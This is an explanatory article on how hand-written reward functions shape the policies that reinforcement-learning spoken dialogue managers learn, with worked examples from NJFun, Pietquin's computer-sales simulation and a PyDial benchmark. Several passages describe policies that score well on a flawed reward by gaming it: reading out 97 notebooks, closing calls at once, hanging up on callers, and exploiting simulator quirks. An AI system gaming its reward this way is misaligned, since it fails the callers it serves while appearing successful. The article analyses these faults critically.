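# Hand-specified rewards in statistical spoken dialogue managers

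## How a spoken dialogue manager is given a goal

A spoken dialogue system is a computer program that people talk to, usually by telephone, to do things like find a train, choose a restaurant or check a bus timetable. Companies mostly use these systems in call centres to reduce the need for human operators. One component, the dialogue manager, chooses what the system does next, such as asking a question, checking an answer, reading out a result or closing the call. Designers traditionally wrote the rules for these choices by hand.

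From the late 1990s, several research groups tried another method, reinforcement learning. They specified a reward, a number the system should receive for a good call, and an algorithm searched for the rules that produced the highest reward. These rules are called the policy, or the strategy in older papers. What such a system learns depends on how well the reward describes a good call and on whether the callers in training resemble the people who later use it.

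### One telephone call

NJFun was an experimental telephone service for finding things to do in New Jersey. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) reproduces a call from a person who wants to taste wine in Lambertville in the morning. NJFun opens with "How may I help you?" and the caller makes the whole request in one sentence. The speech recogniser turns the sound into words, with mistakes such as "find out wineries the in the Lambertville". It also returns a confidence score, a number for how well the words fit the sound. A language-understanding component then extracts slot values from the words. A slot is one piece of information the system needs. NJFun has three, filled in this call with winery, Lambertville and morning.

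In this call, the dialogue manager then accepts the activity without checking, but asks the caller to confirm the town and, after a "yes", the time. It queries the database and gets one match, Poor Richard's Winery, which a text-to-speech component reads out. NJFun asks for a rating of good, so-so or bad, and the caller says "good".

Pietquin's 2008 book chapter, *Optimising Spoken Dialogue Strategies within the Reinforcement Learning Paradigm*, describes the same loop in general terms and includes noise in the channel. The recogniser and the understanding component each attach a confidence measure to their output, and the dialogue manager receives only an estimate of the caller's request, which is often wrong. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, put word error rates in places such as cars and public spaces at 15% to 30%.

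A second NJFun call went badly for this reason. The caller wanted to visit a historic site in Stanhope that morning, but the recogniser added a zoo to the request. NJFun asked whether the caller wanted a zoo, and when the caller said no, it read out its list of activities. It recovered the activity but never got the town. By the time the caller said "Stanhope", NJFun had moved on to the time of day and the recogniser could return only times of day, so it returned nothing. NJFun searched the whole state and found 11 historic sites, and the call was rated "bad".

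With a perfect recogniser, an open question would nearly always be efficient and a check would nearly always waste time. Real recognisers make errors, so the system must decide when to ask an open question and when to check what it heard. Initiative means who steers the dialogue. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning of dialogue management* that under system initiative the system asks narrow questions, and callers give short answers that the recogniser handles better. Under user initiative the system asks an open question, and a practised caller can supply everything at once, but with more errors. NJFun also had a mixed form, which combined a narrow question with a recogniser setting that would still pick up extra information.

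Confirmation is a question that checks a slot value. An explicit confirmation ("Your destination is New York - is that correct?") takes an extra turn. An implicit one includes the check in the next question, for example by asking on what date the caller wants to go to New York. That saves the turn, but Schatzmann and colleagues warn that a wrong value is then slow and awkward to correct. A system can compromise by confirming only when confidence is low. The right threshold is hard to choose by intuition, and Singh and colleagues thought it should be set from data, separately for each situation in a call.

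### States, actions and returns

For an algorithm to make these decisions, researchers have to describe a call as a sequence of states and actions. A state summarises what the dialogue manager needs to know about the call so far to make its next choice. NJFun's state had seven features, including which slot the system was working on, how confident the recogniser was, how often the system had asked, and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. It recorded that the system had a town but not which one, and leaving out such details kept the number of states to 62. An action is one thing the dialogue manager can do in a state, and a policy gives an action for every state. NJFun's builders fixed the obvious choices themselves and left 42 states with two candidate actions each, which makes 2<sup>42</sup> possible policies, more than four trillion.

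After each action the system receives a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a call. In NJFun the reward was zero until the end of the call, when it was +1 if the database query contained exactly the three values in the test caller's instructions and −1 otherwise. The Lambertville call received +1. The Stanhope call counts as −1 because its query had no town in it.

Many systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ at 0.99, a reward of 20 ten turns from now counts as about 18.1. Paek points out in a 2006 position paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, that discounting favours shorter calls, and that 1 − γ can represent the chance that the caller hangs up at any given turn. NJFun used γ = 1 because other reasonable values did not change the policy it learned.

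If the next state depends only on the current state and the action, the description is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states, the actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the expected reward R(s,a). The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the return to expect from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

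The first term is the immediate reward. The sum adds up the value of the best action in each possible next state, weighted by that state's probability. Since Q appears on both sides, the algorithm starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. The best policy then takes the action with the largest Q in each state. In NJFun, the equation carries the final +1 or −1 backwards through the call, so a confirmation in the second turn can get credit for a correct query at the end.

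Singh and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) from 311 real training calls. In these calls, NJFun chose at random between its two candidate actions, opening with the narrow greeting 155 times and the open one 156 times. For each estimate, they divided the number of times action a in state s had led to s′ by the number of times the system had taken a in s.

Pietquin illustrates the assumption that only the current state matters with a train-booking system whose state is three true-or-false values, for departure city, arrival city and time. Because the state records nothing else, the model treats callers as behaving the same way regardless of which cities they named or the order in which they gave the information. He concedes that this is a strong assumption but reports satisfactory results.

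### When the caller's request stays hidden

An MDP assumes that its state is correct. After the Stanhope caller's first sentence, NJFun's activity slot contained "zoo", and the policy's only indication of a possible error was a confidence grade of low, medium or high. Young and colleagues write that work on MDP systems lost momentum because the systems' performance was limited without an explicit model of uncertainty.

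A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) treats the state, including what the caller wants, as hidden. The system receives only observations, such as the recogniser's list of candidate sentences, and the model adds the probability P(o|s′,a) of each observation o given the true state. In place of a single state the system keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After each turn it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

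$$b'(s') = \eta\, P(o \mid s',a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts the state of the call after action a, the factor in front of it gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation, and η rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. This makes a single recognition error less harmful. If a caller repeats a town's name and it keeps appearing in the recogniser's list, the town's probability rises even if it is never ranked first.

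The reward still depends on the true state, because an answer is right or wrong according to what the caller wants. The system therefore works with the average reward under its belief, which Paek writes as:

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_{s} R(s,a)\, b(s)$$

Suppose the belief assigns probability 0.8 to Lambertville and 0.2 to Morristown, and an answer earns a reward of 20 if it is for the right town and 0 otherwise. Answering for Lambertville then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16.

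The Q-value equation still holds when beliefs replace states, but its sum runs over the possible next observations. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces* (2018) treats the POMDP this way, as an MDP whose states are beliefs. Young and colleagues estimate that even a moderately large system can have more than 10<sup>10</sup> states, and as many actions and observations, so researchers compress the belief into a handful of features and solve the equations approximately.

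### The usual reward

Neither framework settles what the reward should be. Most researchers settled on two parts: a success reward, which the system receives at the end if it has completed the caller's task, and a turn penalty, a fixed amount for every system turn. In the commonest version the success reward is 20 and the turn penalty is 1:

$$R = 20 \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - T$$

T is the number of turns, and the indicator is 1 for a successful call and 0 otherwise. An eight-turn call scores 12 if it succeeds and −8 if it fails.

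Young and colleagues report simulated tests of a tourist-information system with this reward. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) used it for a live telephone service covering about 150 restaurants in Cambridge, England. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) used it to compare learning algorithms, with calls of at most 25 turns and a discount factor of 0.99. The reward also came with PyDial, a public software package for building dialogue systems, and *Cross-domain Dialogue Policy Transfer via Simultaneous Speech-act and Slot Alignment* (2018) adopted it from there. *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (2021) calls it the most common choice for task-oriented dialogue.

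Systems that share this formula define success somewhat differently. In the tourist-information tests, the system had to offer a suitable venue and give all the further details. The 2018 transfer study also counted a call as successful if the system correctly told the user that nothing matched. Other projects used different reward terms. NJFun had no turn penalty. An early flight-information system by Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert penalized turns, database retrievals and reading out too many flights, according to Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*.

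Some evidence supported the choice of terms. When the PARADISE method is used to fit such weights to callers' satisfaction ratings, success and length are typically the most important predictors, and Young and colleagues give this as the reason most systems optimise those two. The weights had weaker support, as Frampton and Lemon found that most of the groups they surveyed had set them "in a fairly ad hoc manner".

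### Why researchers wanted an explicit objective

The alternative was to design strategies by hand. Schatzmann and colleagues repeat an older description of dialogue design as "an art, rather than a science". Experts usually wrote a few strategies, built a system that could run each of them, tested them on people and kept the best one. The trials needed many subjects, and the results were hard to interpret because satisfaction has many causes and even the order in which subjects tried the strategies could bias it. The trials also didn't show how far the winner fell short of the best possible strategy, since they covered only a handful of candidates and a system such as NJFun had four trillion possible strategies.

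In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert proposed treating dialogue design as an optimisation problem, with an objective function that covers whatever dimensions of dialogue matter for the application. Speech recognition was an encouraging precedent, because engineers had long trained recognisers as statistical models against a clear criterion. Paek thinks reinforcement learning appealed to speech researchers partly because it put dialogue management into the same framework. Developers could hope to take the "art" out of the process and build applications faster.

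According to Pietquin, learning from examples of good dialogues was not practical, because nobody can say after a call what the perfect sequence of exchanges would have been, and people are better at criticising a dialogue than at producing a good example. With a reward, designers only need to judge how well the call went.

Paek also notes that the parallel with speech recognition fails because a recogniser's output is right or wrong word by word, while dialogue has no standard that clear. He calls the reward perhaps the most hand-crafted part of the framework, and says that designers almost always set it by intuition although the system's behaviour is very sensitive to it. His position paper offers no measurements for this, but Frampton and Lemon reach a similar view in their survey. Much of the hand-crafting had moved from the policy to the reward, where its effects are harder to trace.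 Paek's example is a developer whose customer complains about one odd action several turns into a call. The developer of a hand-written system can edit a rule, but fixing a learned system may mean changing the reward, the states or the discount factor, and any of these can alter its behaviour elsewhere.

### Four sources of an unintended policy

An unintended policy scores well on the written reward but behaves in a way its designers did not want or expect. Four faults can produce such a policy, and they need different repairs.

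*Wrong weights* are the simplest case, in which the reward contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions. Paek imagines an airline system that penalizes every turn. The penalty suits a caller who wants to buy a ticket but works against one who is comparing holiday prices and would happily talk for longer.

A *missing term* is a quantity that designers or callers care about but the reward leaves out. The usual reward penalises three useful questions and one question asked three times equally, so training discourages the repetition only if it also lowers the chance of success. NJFun optimised task completion alone, and its callers' satisfaction did not measurably improve. Designers often make up for a missing term by removing actions instead of changing the reward. NJFun could not say goodbye in its first turn, and Young and colleagues mention hand-written rules that make a system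 collect a password before it transfers money.

With a *wrong model of callers*, the algorithm maximises the reward for people who do not exist, even though the reward itself may be fine. The likeliest source of this error is a simulated user, a program that plays the caller in training. Young and colleagues warn that POMDP optimisation is extremely good at exploiting a simulator's inconsistencies. Training on real callers can also skew the policy. Singh and colleagues suspected that their policy slightly favoured practised callers, because each training subject had six tasks to complete and so had time to learn the system.

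*Unfinished learning* means that the algorithm has not yet found the policy the reward favours, whether or not that reward reflects what the designers want. It may have seen too few calls, or its approximation may be too crude. Eight of NJFun's states came up fewer than ten times in training, and the learned choices there are little better than guesses. One POMDP method that Young and colleagues review needs around 100,000 dialogues to optimise a policy. More training cures this fault, but when the model of callers is wrong, more training can make the policy worse, because a longer search finds more of the simulator's quirks.

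To tell the four causes apart, designers can take the policy they would have preferred and score it on the written reward. If it scores higher than the learned policy with the same callers as in training, the learning is unfinished. If it scores lower in simulation but higher with real callers, the model of callers is at fault. If it scores lower with both, the reward has the wrong weights or omits something. Testing with real callers takes many calls. Singh and colleagues compared their learned policy with five standard hand-designed ones by using the training calls that happened to follow each, and found between 5 and 15 calls per policy.

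## Trading task success against dialogue length

Every extra question takes the caller's time and risks another recognition error, but it may also make the call more likely to succeed. The reward determines how much a turn must raise the chance of success to be worthwhile. In a small enough task, one can work out by hand which policy follows from a given set of weights.

### Asking for a day and a month

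Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert include a task in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* in which a system has to fill in a form with a date. The system can ask for the day, ask for the month, ask for the whole date in one open question, or close the call and submit the form as it stands. The state records whatever the system has of the day and month. Barzilay (2004) counts 411 states in the MIT lecture slides *Dialogue Systems*: one empty state, 12 with only a month, 31 with only a day, 366 with a complete date, and a final state.

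The objective is a cost, so lower is better. The system pays W<sub>i</sub> for every interaction, including the closing one, W<sub>e</sub> for every wrong value on the submitted form, and W<sub>f</sub> for every value still missing. The recogniser gets a value wrong with probability p₁ after the open question and p₂ after a narrow one. Normally p₂ is smaller, because a narrow question limits what the caller is likely to say. The expected costs of the three strategies are:

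$$C_{\text{close at once}} = W_i + 2W_f$$

$$C_{\text{open question}} = 2W_i + 2p_1W_e$$

$$C_{\text{two narrow questions}} = 3W_i + 2p_2W_e$$

Closing the dialogue at once takes one interaction and leaves both values blank. Asking the open question takes two interactions, the question and the goodbye, and leaves no blanks, but on average 2p₁ of the values are wrong. Asking separately for the day and the month takes three interactions and lowers the expected number of wrong values to 2p₂.

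Subtracting one cost from another gives the conditions under which each strategy is best. Two narrow questions beat the open one when

$$p_1 - p_2 > \frac{W_i}{2W_e}$$

so the drop in the error rate, which counts twice because there are two values, has to pay for one more interaction. Closing at once beats two narrow questions when

$$p_2 > \frac{W_f - W_i}{W_e}$$

and it beats the open question when

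$$p_1 > \frac{2W_f - W_i}{2W_e}$$

Barzilay gives only the p₂ condition for closing the dialogue at once, which is enough when the narrow questions are better than the open one. Otherwise the open question can still be the best choice, so the p₁ condition must hold too.

The system could also ask for one value, leave the other blank and close. The cost of this strategy is 2W<sub>i</sub> + W<sub>f</sub> + p₂W<sub>e</sub>, halfway between the costs of closing at once and asking both narrow questions. It can therefore never be lower than both, so the comparison needs only the other three strategies.

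With W<sub>i</sub> = 1, W<sub>e</sub> = 5 and W<sub>f</sub> = 3, a wrong value is worse than a missing one, and both are worse than an extra turn. Narrow questions are worth their extra turn if they lower the error rate by more than 0.1. Ending the dialogue immediately is best when p₁ is above 0.5 and p₂ is above 0.4.

| Error rate, open question | Error rate, narrow questions | Close at once | Open question | Two narrow questions |
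|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 7 | **3.5** | 4 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 7 | 5 | **4** |
| 0.45 | 0.42 | 7 | **6.5** | 7.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | **7** | 8 | 8 |

As expected, the first two rows show the system asking for everything at once with a good recogniser and step by step when open answers become much less reliable. In the third row, p₂ alone would suggest closing, but the open question has a lower cost. In the last row, the lowest-cost policy is to answer the telephone, say goodbye and submit an empty form.

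### Is closing at once a mistake?

Leaving both slots blank is the optimal policy under this cost function. Each blank slot costs 3, while asking for it costs 1 for the turn plus 5 times the chance of an error, which comes to 3.5 at an error rate of 0.5. Further training or a better simulated caller would not change this, because the error rates are given. A designer would probably have wanted two narrow questions, but they cost 8 in total, against 7 for leaving both slots blank. Any fault must be in the weights or in what the cost function leaves out.

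Whether the weights are wrong depends on what happens to the form afterwards. Suppose a clerk rings back whoever submitted a blank form and processes the rest without checking. A wrong date then leads to a wrong booking, while a missing one leads to a telephone call, so it makes sense to penalise a blank less. If the recogniser gets half of all dates wrong, it is better for that service if the system doesn't try to collect them. If nobody rings back, a blank form is as useless to the caller as a wrong one, and the penalty of 3 for a blank is too low.

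Raising W<sub>f</sub> to 5, the same as the weight for an error, moves the thresholds for closing up to p₂ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.9. When W<sub>f</sub> is 5.5 or more, closing at once is never optimal, whatever the error rates. But then the optimal system will question a caller it cannot understand and submit a date that is almost certainly wrong, which isn't obviously an improvement. At high error rates, all of the available actions are bad. A designer would want to add another action, such as passing the caller to a person, and changing the three weights cannot do that.

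The cost function also has no term for ending a call without giving the caller an answer. Someone who waits and hears only a goodbye is worse off than someone whose form has two blanks, and will probably call again. The problem is therefore arguably a missing term as well as a wrong weight. This is a worked example with no real callers.

The usual reward of 20 for success and −1 per turn leads to a different choice in the same problem. Suppose that errors in the day and the month are independent and that success means getting both right. With error rates of 0.6 for the open question and 0.5 for the narrow ones, the open question succeeds with probability 0.16 and scores 1.2 on average, two narrow questions succeed with probability 0.25 and score 2, and closing at once scores −1. The system therefore asks both narrow questions and submits a form with a mistake three times out of four. Because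 the reward gives 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer, a system trained on it has no incentive to withhold a doubtful answer.

### The flight-information experiment

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert then applied the method to a larger task, in which a caller asks for flights and the system has to narrow the request down, query a database and read out what it finds. The objective had four terms:

$$C = W_iN_i + W_rN_r + W_of_o(N_o) + W_sF_s$$

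N<sub>i</sub> is the length of the dialogue, N<sub>r</sub> is the number of records retrieved from the database, f<sub>o</sub>(N<sub>o</sub>) is the cost of presenting the data to the caller, and F<sub>s</sub> is a measure of task success. Since the sum is a cost, the last term has to penalize failure.

Each term on its own would produce a useless system. A system penalized only for the records it retrieves would do best never to query the database. One penalized only for turns would do best to end the dialogue at once, and one penalized only for presenting data would do best to withhold its results. A system penalized only for failure could ask twenty questions or read out hundreds of flights without penalty. The terms produce a sensible policy only when they balance each other, which depends on their relative sizes.

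The state consisted of three templates, covering the caller's request, the data and the system's past actions. The researchers first used supervised learning to estimate a simulated user from recorded dialogues, then trained the system against it by reinforcement learning. The simulated user's reply depended only on the system's latest action. The simulation left out recognition errors, so the system received every answer as the simulated user had given it.

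In Barzilay's summary, the optimal policy greets the caller, asks questions that constrain the search, and queries the database. If nothing matches, it asks the caller to relax a requirement and queries again. It then presents the result and closes. Early in training, a system could still close such a call at once. A learner that hasn't yet found out how to complete a call is penalised for each additional question and usually fails anyway, so closing immediately may be the best option it has found. More training would then remove the behaviour, whereas in the day-and-month example it would reinforce it.

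The flight experiment had no recognition errors, so the condition that made closing worthwhile in the date example could not arise, and the experiment was only a mild test of the weights. The researchers judged the resulting strategy by its likeness to strategies that several research groups had designed by hand. This is reasonable evidence that the method works, since nobody had programmed the behaviour in. But they claim only that it is possible to find a simple criterion, a state representation and a simulated user that together produce such behaviour. This leaves open how many other plausible criteria would have produced something else, and a designer with no good strategy for comparison could not check the result this way.

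Goddeau and Pineau (2000), in *Fast Reinforcement Learning of Dialog Strategies*, extended this line of work to calls with speech recognition errors. They also looked for ways to train on less data, because they saw the difficulty of training such dialogue managers as a serious obstacle to deploying them.

### Ninety-seven notebooks

Pietquin ran three simulated experiments that show what happens when one of these checks is missing. His system helps a caller choose a computer from a database of 350 configurations. The caller may specify a notebook or a desktop and any of six features, such as the processor and the amount of memory. The system can greet, ask about one feature, ask an open question, confirm one value or all of them, ask the caller to relax a requirement, query the database, or close, which includes reading out the results of the last query.

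The cost rose with dialogue duration and fell with the recogniser's confidence and with task completion. In the first experiment, duration was the number of turns the caller noticed, and task completion was the number of features on which the *best* of the presented computers matched the caller's wishes.

The learned policy consisted of a greeting, a database query and a goodbye. In Pietquin's sample call, the caller says "I'd like to buy a Notebook", and the system finds 97 notebooks and presents all of them. The policy asked almost no questions, averaging 0.06 constraining questions per call and no open ones. It did very well by the measure it was trained on. Dialogues averaged 2.25 user turns, and the best match agreed with the caller's wishes on 6.7 of seven features, though the average computer on the list matched on only 1.2 features. Pietquin calls the strategy "definitely not suitable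 for a real system", especially if the results have to be spoken.

He noticed the problem because he had also computed the average match, which was not part of the cost, and had looked at how often the policy used each action. The duration, the number of turns and the best match all looked fine.

For the second experiment he made the average match the measure of task completion and added a feature to the state for whether the last query had returned many records or few. In the third he counted system turns instead of user turns, so that database queries also cost something. For each experiment he simulated 10,000 dialogues with the learned policy:

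| What the cost counted | User turns | System turns | Database queries | Best match | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turns, best match | 2.25 | 3.35 | 1.10 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| User turns, average match | 5.75 | 8.88 | 3.13 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| System turns, average match | 6.77 | 7.99 | 1.22 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

When the cost included the average match, the system kept asking questions until the list was short. Its sample call ends with three computers. The extra questions added 3.5 user turns per call and did not change the best match.

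Pietquin changed the state and the cost together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects, but there is a good argument that the cost was at fault. Adding a computer to a list can never lower the list's best match, so a system scored by the best match gains nothing by shortening the list, even if it tracks the list's length. The objective for the flight system had a separate penalty for presenting data, which would have directly discouraged listing the 97 notebooks.

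The last, smaller change penalized database queries as heavily as questions. The system then made 1.22 queries per call instead of 3.13, but it asked more questions first, so callers had one more turn on average. Pietquin made the change because queries to a larger database could be slow. With a fast database, callers would answer the extra questions without saving any time. The term "turn penalty" leaves unclear whether the penalty counts the caller's turns or the machine's.

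He concludes that a correctly set-up algorithm can produce an acceptable strategy, but that small changes in the parameters "could lead to silly strategies unsuitable for use in real conditions". Three experiments on one simulated task are weak evidence for such a general warning, though they do show that a silly strategy can produce better measured results than an acceptable one.

### What 20 for success and 1 per turn implies

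The later standard reward has only two terms, and researchers justify the turn penalty only briefly. *Cross-domain Dialogue Policy Transfer via Simultaneous Speech-act and Slot Alignment* says the penalty is meant to punish longer dialogues, and *Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Learning from Failures* (2018) says it is meant to encourage shorter ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) states the premise most directly of the three: "The assumption here is that shorter dialogue is better."

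Some charge for length is hard to avoid. Without it, and with no discounting, a call that succeeds after fifteen turns scores the same as one that succeeds after five, and the algorithm has no reason to choose the shorter. The size of the charge is a separate matter. If a call succeeds with probability p and takes T turns, its expected reward is 20p − T. One more turn that raises the probability from p to p′ is worth taking only if

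$$20p' - (T+1) > 20p - T \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p' - p > \tfrac{1}{20}$$

With a reward of 20 for success and −1 per turn, a turn has to add more than five percentage points to the chance of success. A question that would rescue one caller in twenty-five adds only four points, so it is not worth making all twenty-five sit through it. Only the ratio of the two rewards matters, so 100 for success and −5 per turn leads to the same policy. Raising the success reward to 40 while keeping the turn penalty at −1 halves the requirement to 2.5 points.

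Five points per turn may well be about right for a caller in a hurry who can ring again, but it seems far too high for somebody who needs the last train home. Designers can use satisfaction surveys to ask callers about this rate indirectly, or they can try several rates and compare the resulting policies. The number 20 alone doesn't show that choosing it involves a judgement about how to trade success against length.

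*A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* compares a hand-written policy with four learning algorithms, each trained on 4,000 simulated dialogues per task. It uses the usual reward, which trades task success against dialogue length. The benchmark has 18 tasks, covering three subject areas (restaurants in Cambridge, restaurants in San Francisco and laptops) under six combinations of noise, caller behaviour and restrictions on the system's actions. Overall, the hand-written policy did best, with a success rate of 92.1% and an average reward of 9.8, against 80.7% and 7.3 for the best algorithm.

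A learned policy had a higher average reward than the hand-written one in only three of the 18 tasks, all about Cambridge restaurants. In each of the three, the learned policies that beat it succeeded in fewer calls. The clearest case is the task where callers volunteer little information and the error rate is 15%. The hand-written policy succeeded in 95.9% of calls, with an average reward of 9.7. The best learned policy, trained with the eNAC algorithm, succeeded in 91.6%, with an average reward of 10.5.

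The reward is 20 times the success rate minus the length, so the average length works out to about 9.5 turns for the hand-written policy and 7.8 for the learned one. The learned policy saved 1.7 turns per call but failed about twice as many callers, 8.4% against 4.1%. One turn is worth five percentage points of success under this reward, so saving 1.7 turns outweighs a loss of up to 8.5 points, and the learned policy scores higher. Similarly, in the averages over all 18 tasks, a deep Q-network (DQN), another of the algorithms, earned a slightly higher reward than eNAC, 6.8 to 6.7, with a success rate 4.3 points lower.

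The trade-off does not make the learned policies unintended in a strong sense. The benchmark's builders published success rates next to rewards, so readers can see the trade-off, and some designers might accept it. But the builders highlighted the best learned policy in each task by reward, so a reader who relied only on the highlighting would sometimes pick the system that fails more callers.

### When it pays to hang up

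The reward of 20 and −1 also determines when a system that is free to end the call should give up on a caller. Suppose that finishing the task would take n more turns on average and succeed with probability p. Going on is worth 20p − n, and stopping now is worth 0, since the goodbye itself has to come in either case. The system should therefore hang up when

$$20p < n$$

If ten more turns are needed, the system should stop when the chance of success falls below 50%. If four more are needed, the threshold is 20%. Turns already taken don't affect the decision, because they count the same whether the system stops or continues.

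The plan used to calculate n and p may include giving up later. Suppose one more question has a one-in-ten chance of clearing up a misunderstanding, after which the task needs two further turns and is certain to succeed. If the question doesn't help, the system stops. Asking has an expected reward of 0.1 × (20 − 2) − 1 = 0.8, so it is better than stopping now, even though the call will probably fail. An optimal system gives up only when no such plan has a higher expected reward than stopping immediately.

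The effect of this rule depends on the turn limit. In the 2018 transfer study, a call had to succeed within 20 turns, so no successful call could score below 0. The benchmark allowed 25 turns, and a call that succeeds on turn 25 scores −5. A goodbye in the first turn scores −1 if it ends the call, so a system that could predict from the start that a caller would need 22 turns or more would score highest by ending the call immediately.

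Designers usually prevent this by removing the option. The benchmark's system can say "bye", but in most tasks heuristic rules called action masks limit which actions it can take at a given point. In three of the six tasks without masks, the A2C algorithm learned policies that scored between −3.1 and −6.0, worse than saying goodbye immediately.

By the same subtraction as before, these policies' calls lasted between ten and twelve turns on average, and 27% to 39% of them succeeded, so the policies weren't hanging up early. They just hadn't learned very much yet. But a policy at that stage could raise its score a good deal by learning to end calls early, and designers who stopped training once it had learned this would have a system that hangs up on people.

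A penalty for failure changes the arithmetic. If the system loses F whenever a call ends without success, for whatever reason, hanging up is no longer free. The rule becomes (20 + F)p < n, and the system is more patient. If the penalty applies only to wrong answers, and the system can end the call or pass it on without paying, the effect is different. With a success reward of S, and leaving turns aside, attempting an answer is worthwhile when

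$$Sp - F(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{S+F}$$

With S and F both at 20, the system answers if it is more than 50% sure. Raising S to 40 or lowering F to 10 reduces that threshold to one in three. *Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Learning from Failures*, which trains a movie-booking system on simulated users, reports the same tendency from its researchers' earlier work: a higher success bonus or a lower failure penalty encourages more risk-taking. The date example also fits this pattern, since the system loses 5 for a wrong value but can limit the loss to 3 by leaving it blank. The same balance determines whether a system should check a doubtful value or act on it.

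### The discount factor as a second length penalty

A discount factor γ below 1 adds a second penalty on length to the per-turn one in 20 · success − T, because it makes a later success worth less. The benchmark used γ = 0.99 in training but reported the undiscounted reward, so the algorithms maximised a slightly different quantity from the one in the results.

The size of the effect follows from comparing a call of T turns with one that takes a turn more. The turn penalties for the first T turns are the same in both. In the shorter call the success reward arrives with a factor of γ<sup>T−1</sup>, and in the longer one with γ<sup>T</sup>, together with one more penalty of γ<sup>T</sup>. The extra turn pays if

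$$20p'\gamma^{T} - \gamma^{T} > 20p\,\gamma^{T-1} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p' - p > \frac{1}{20} + p\left(\frac{1}{\gamma} - 1\right)$$

The first part is the familiar five points. The second is the additional penalty from discounting. This penalty does not depend on T, so it is the same early and late in the call, but it grows with p because there is more to lose from delay when a call is going well.

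The table gives the gain needed to justify an extra turn when the chance of success is already 80%. It also gives the chance of success below which a system should hang up if finishing would take exactly ten more turns, with the discount applied to the penalties as well.

| Discount factor | Gain needed for one more turn | Hang up below, with ten turns to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 50% |
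| 0.99 | 5.8 points | 52% |
| 0.95 | 9.2 points | 64% |
| 0.90 | 13.9 points | 84% |

When γ is 0.99, discounting makes little difference, and designers can probably ignore it. At 0.95 it nearly doubles the effective penalty for each turn. At 0.90 a system with a five-in-six chance of helping the caller within ten turns would get a higher expected return by ending the call. These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment, but they show why a designer who adjusts γ to make learning more stable may end up with a noticeably more abrupt system.

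Discounting alone makes a system hurry, but it never makes hanging up early the better choice. Without a turn penalty, a long call at worst earns a success reward discounted almost to nothing, which is still no worse than the 0 for hanging up. Adding a turn penalty can make hanging up better, and discounting then raises the threshold.

Paek interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the caller hangs up at any given turn, which would let designers set γ from evidence. If γ is 0.99, one caller in a hundred hangs up at each turn, or just under 10% over ten turns, and a telephone service could compare these rates with its own call records.

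## Rewards when the system is unsure what the caller said

The date example used fixed error rates, but on a real call the risk of error changes with every answer, and the system has to decide each time whether to check what it heard. A hand-written manager usually does this with a confidence threshold that its designer picked. A POMDP manager instead takes the action with the highest expected reward under its belief, so the reward determines the point at which it stops checking, even if the designer never works out where that point is.

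### Finding the threshold

Suppose a system believes with probability b that the caller wants Lambertville. It can submit Lambertville as the answer, or it can ask the caller to confirm it first. A correct submission earns 10, a wrong one loses 10, and each extra turn costs 1. Assume that the caller's yes or no always reveals the truth, and that after a no the caller supplies the right town in one more turn. Simply repeating the original question would be less reliable, because the recogniser could make the same mistake again. The two options are then worth:

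$$\text{submit: } 10b - 10(1-b) = 20b - 10$$

$$\text{confirm: } -1 + 10b + 9(1-b) = 8 + b$$

Submitting and confirming have the same expected reward at b = 18/19, or about 0.947. At a belief of 0.9, the expected reward is 8 for submitting and 8.9 for confirming, so the system asks the caller to confirm. At 0.97, it is 9.4 for submitting and 8.97 for confirming, so the system submits.

The same argument works for any reward S for a correct submission, loss F for a wrong one and turn cost c. Confirming costs c for certain. When the value is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − b, confirming turns a loss of F into a gain of S at the price of one more turn, so it saves S + F − c. The system should therefore confirm as long as (1 − b)(S + F − c) is greater than c, which puts the threshold at

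$$b^{*} = 1 - \frac{c}{S+F-c}$$

| Correct submission | Wrong submission | Cost of a turn | Confirms below a belief of |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 | 1 | 0.947 |
| +10 | −10 | 4 | 0.75 |
| +10 | −100 | 1 | 0.991 |
| +20 | 0 | 1 | 0.947 |
| +100 | −100 | 1 | 0.995 |

With a turn cost of 4, the system will submit an answer that has almost one chance in four of being wrong. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong submission, it will query a value that it is 99% sure of, although 99 of every 100 callers asked will say yes. Each behaviour is optimal for its reward. A designer who raised the turn cost from 1 to 4 to shorten calls might not realise that the change would also stop the system checking most of its doubtful answers.

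The usual reward, in the fourth row, gives the same threshold as +10 and −10 because the two rewards differ by 10 on every call that ends in a submission. It has no explicit penalty for a wrong answer, but losing the 20 has the same effect.

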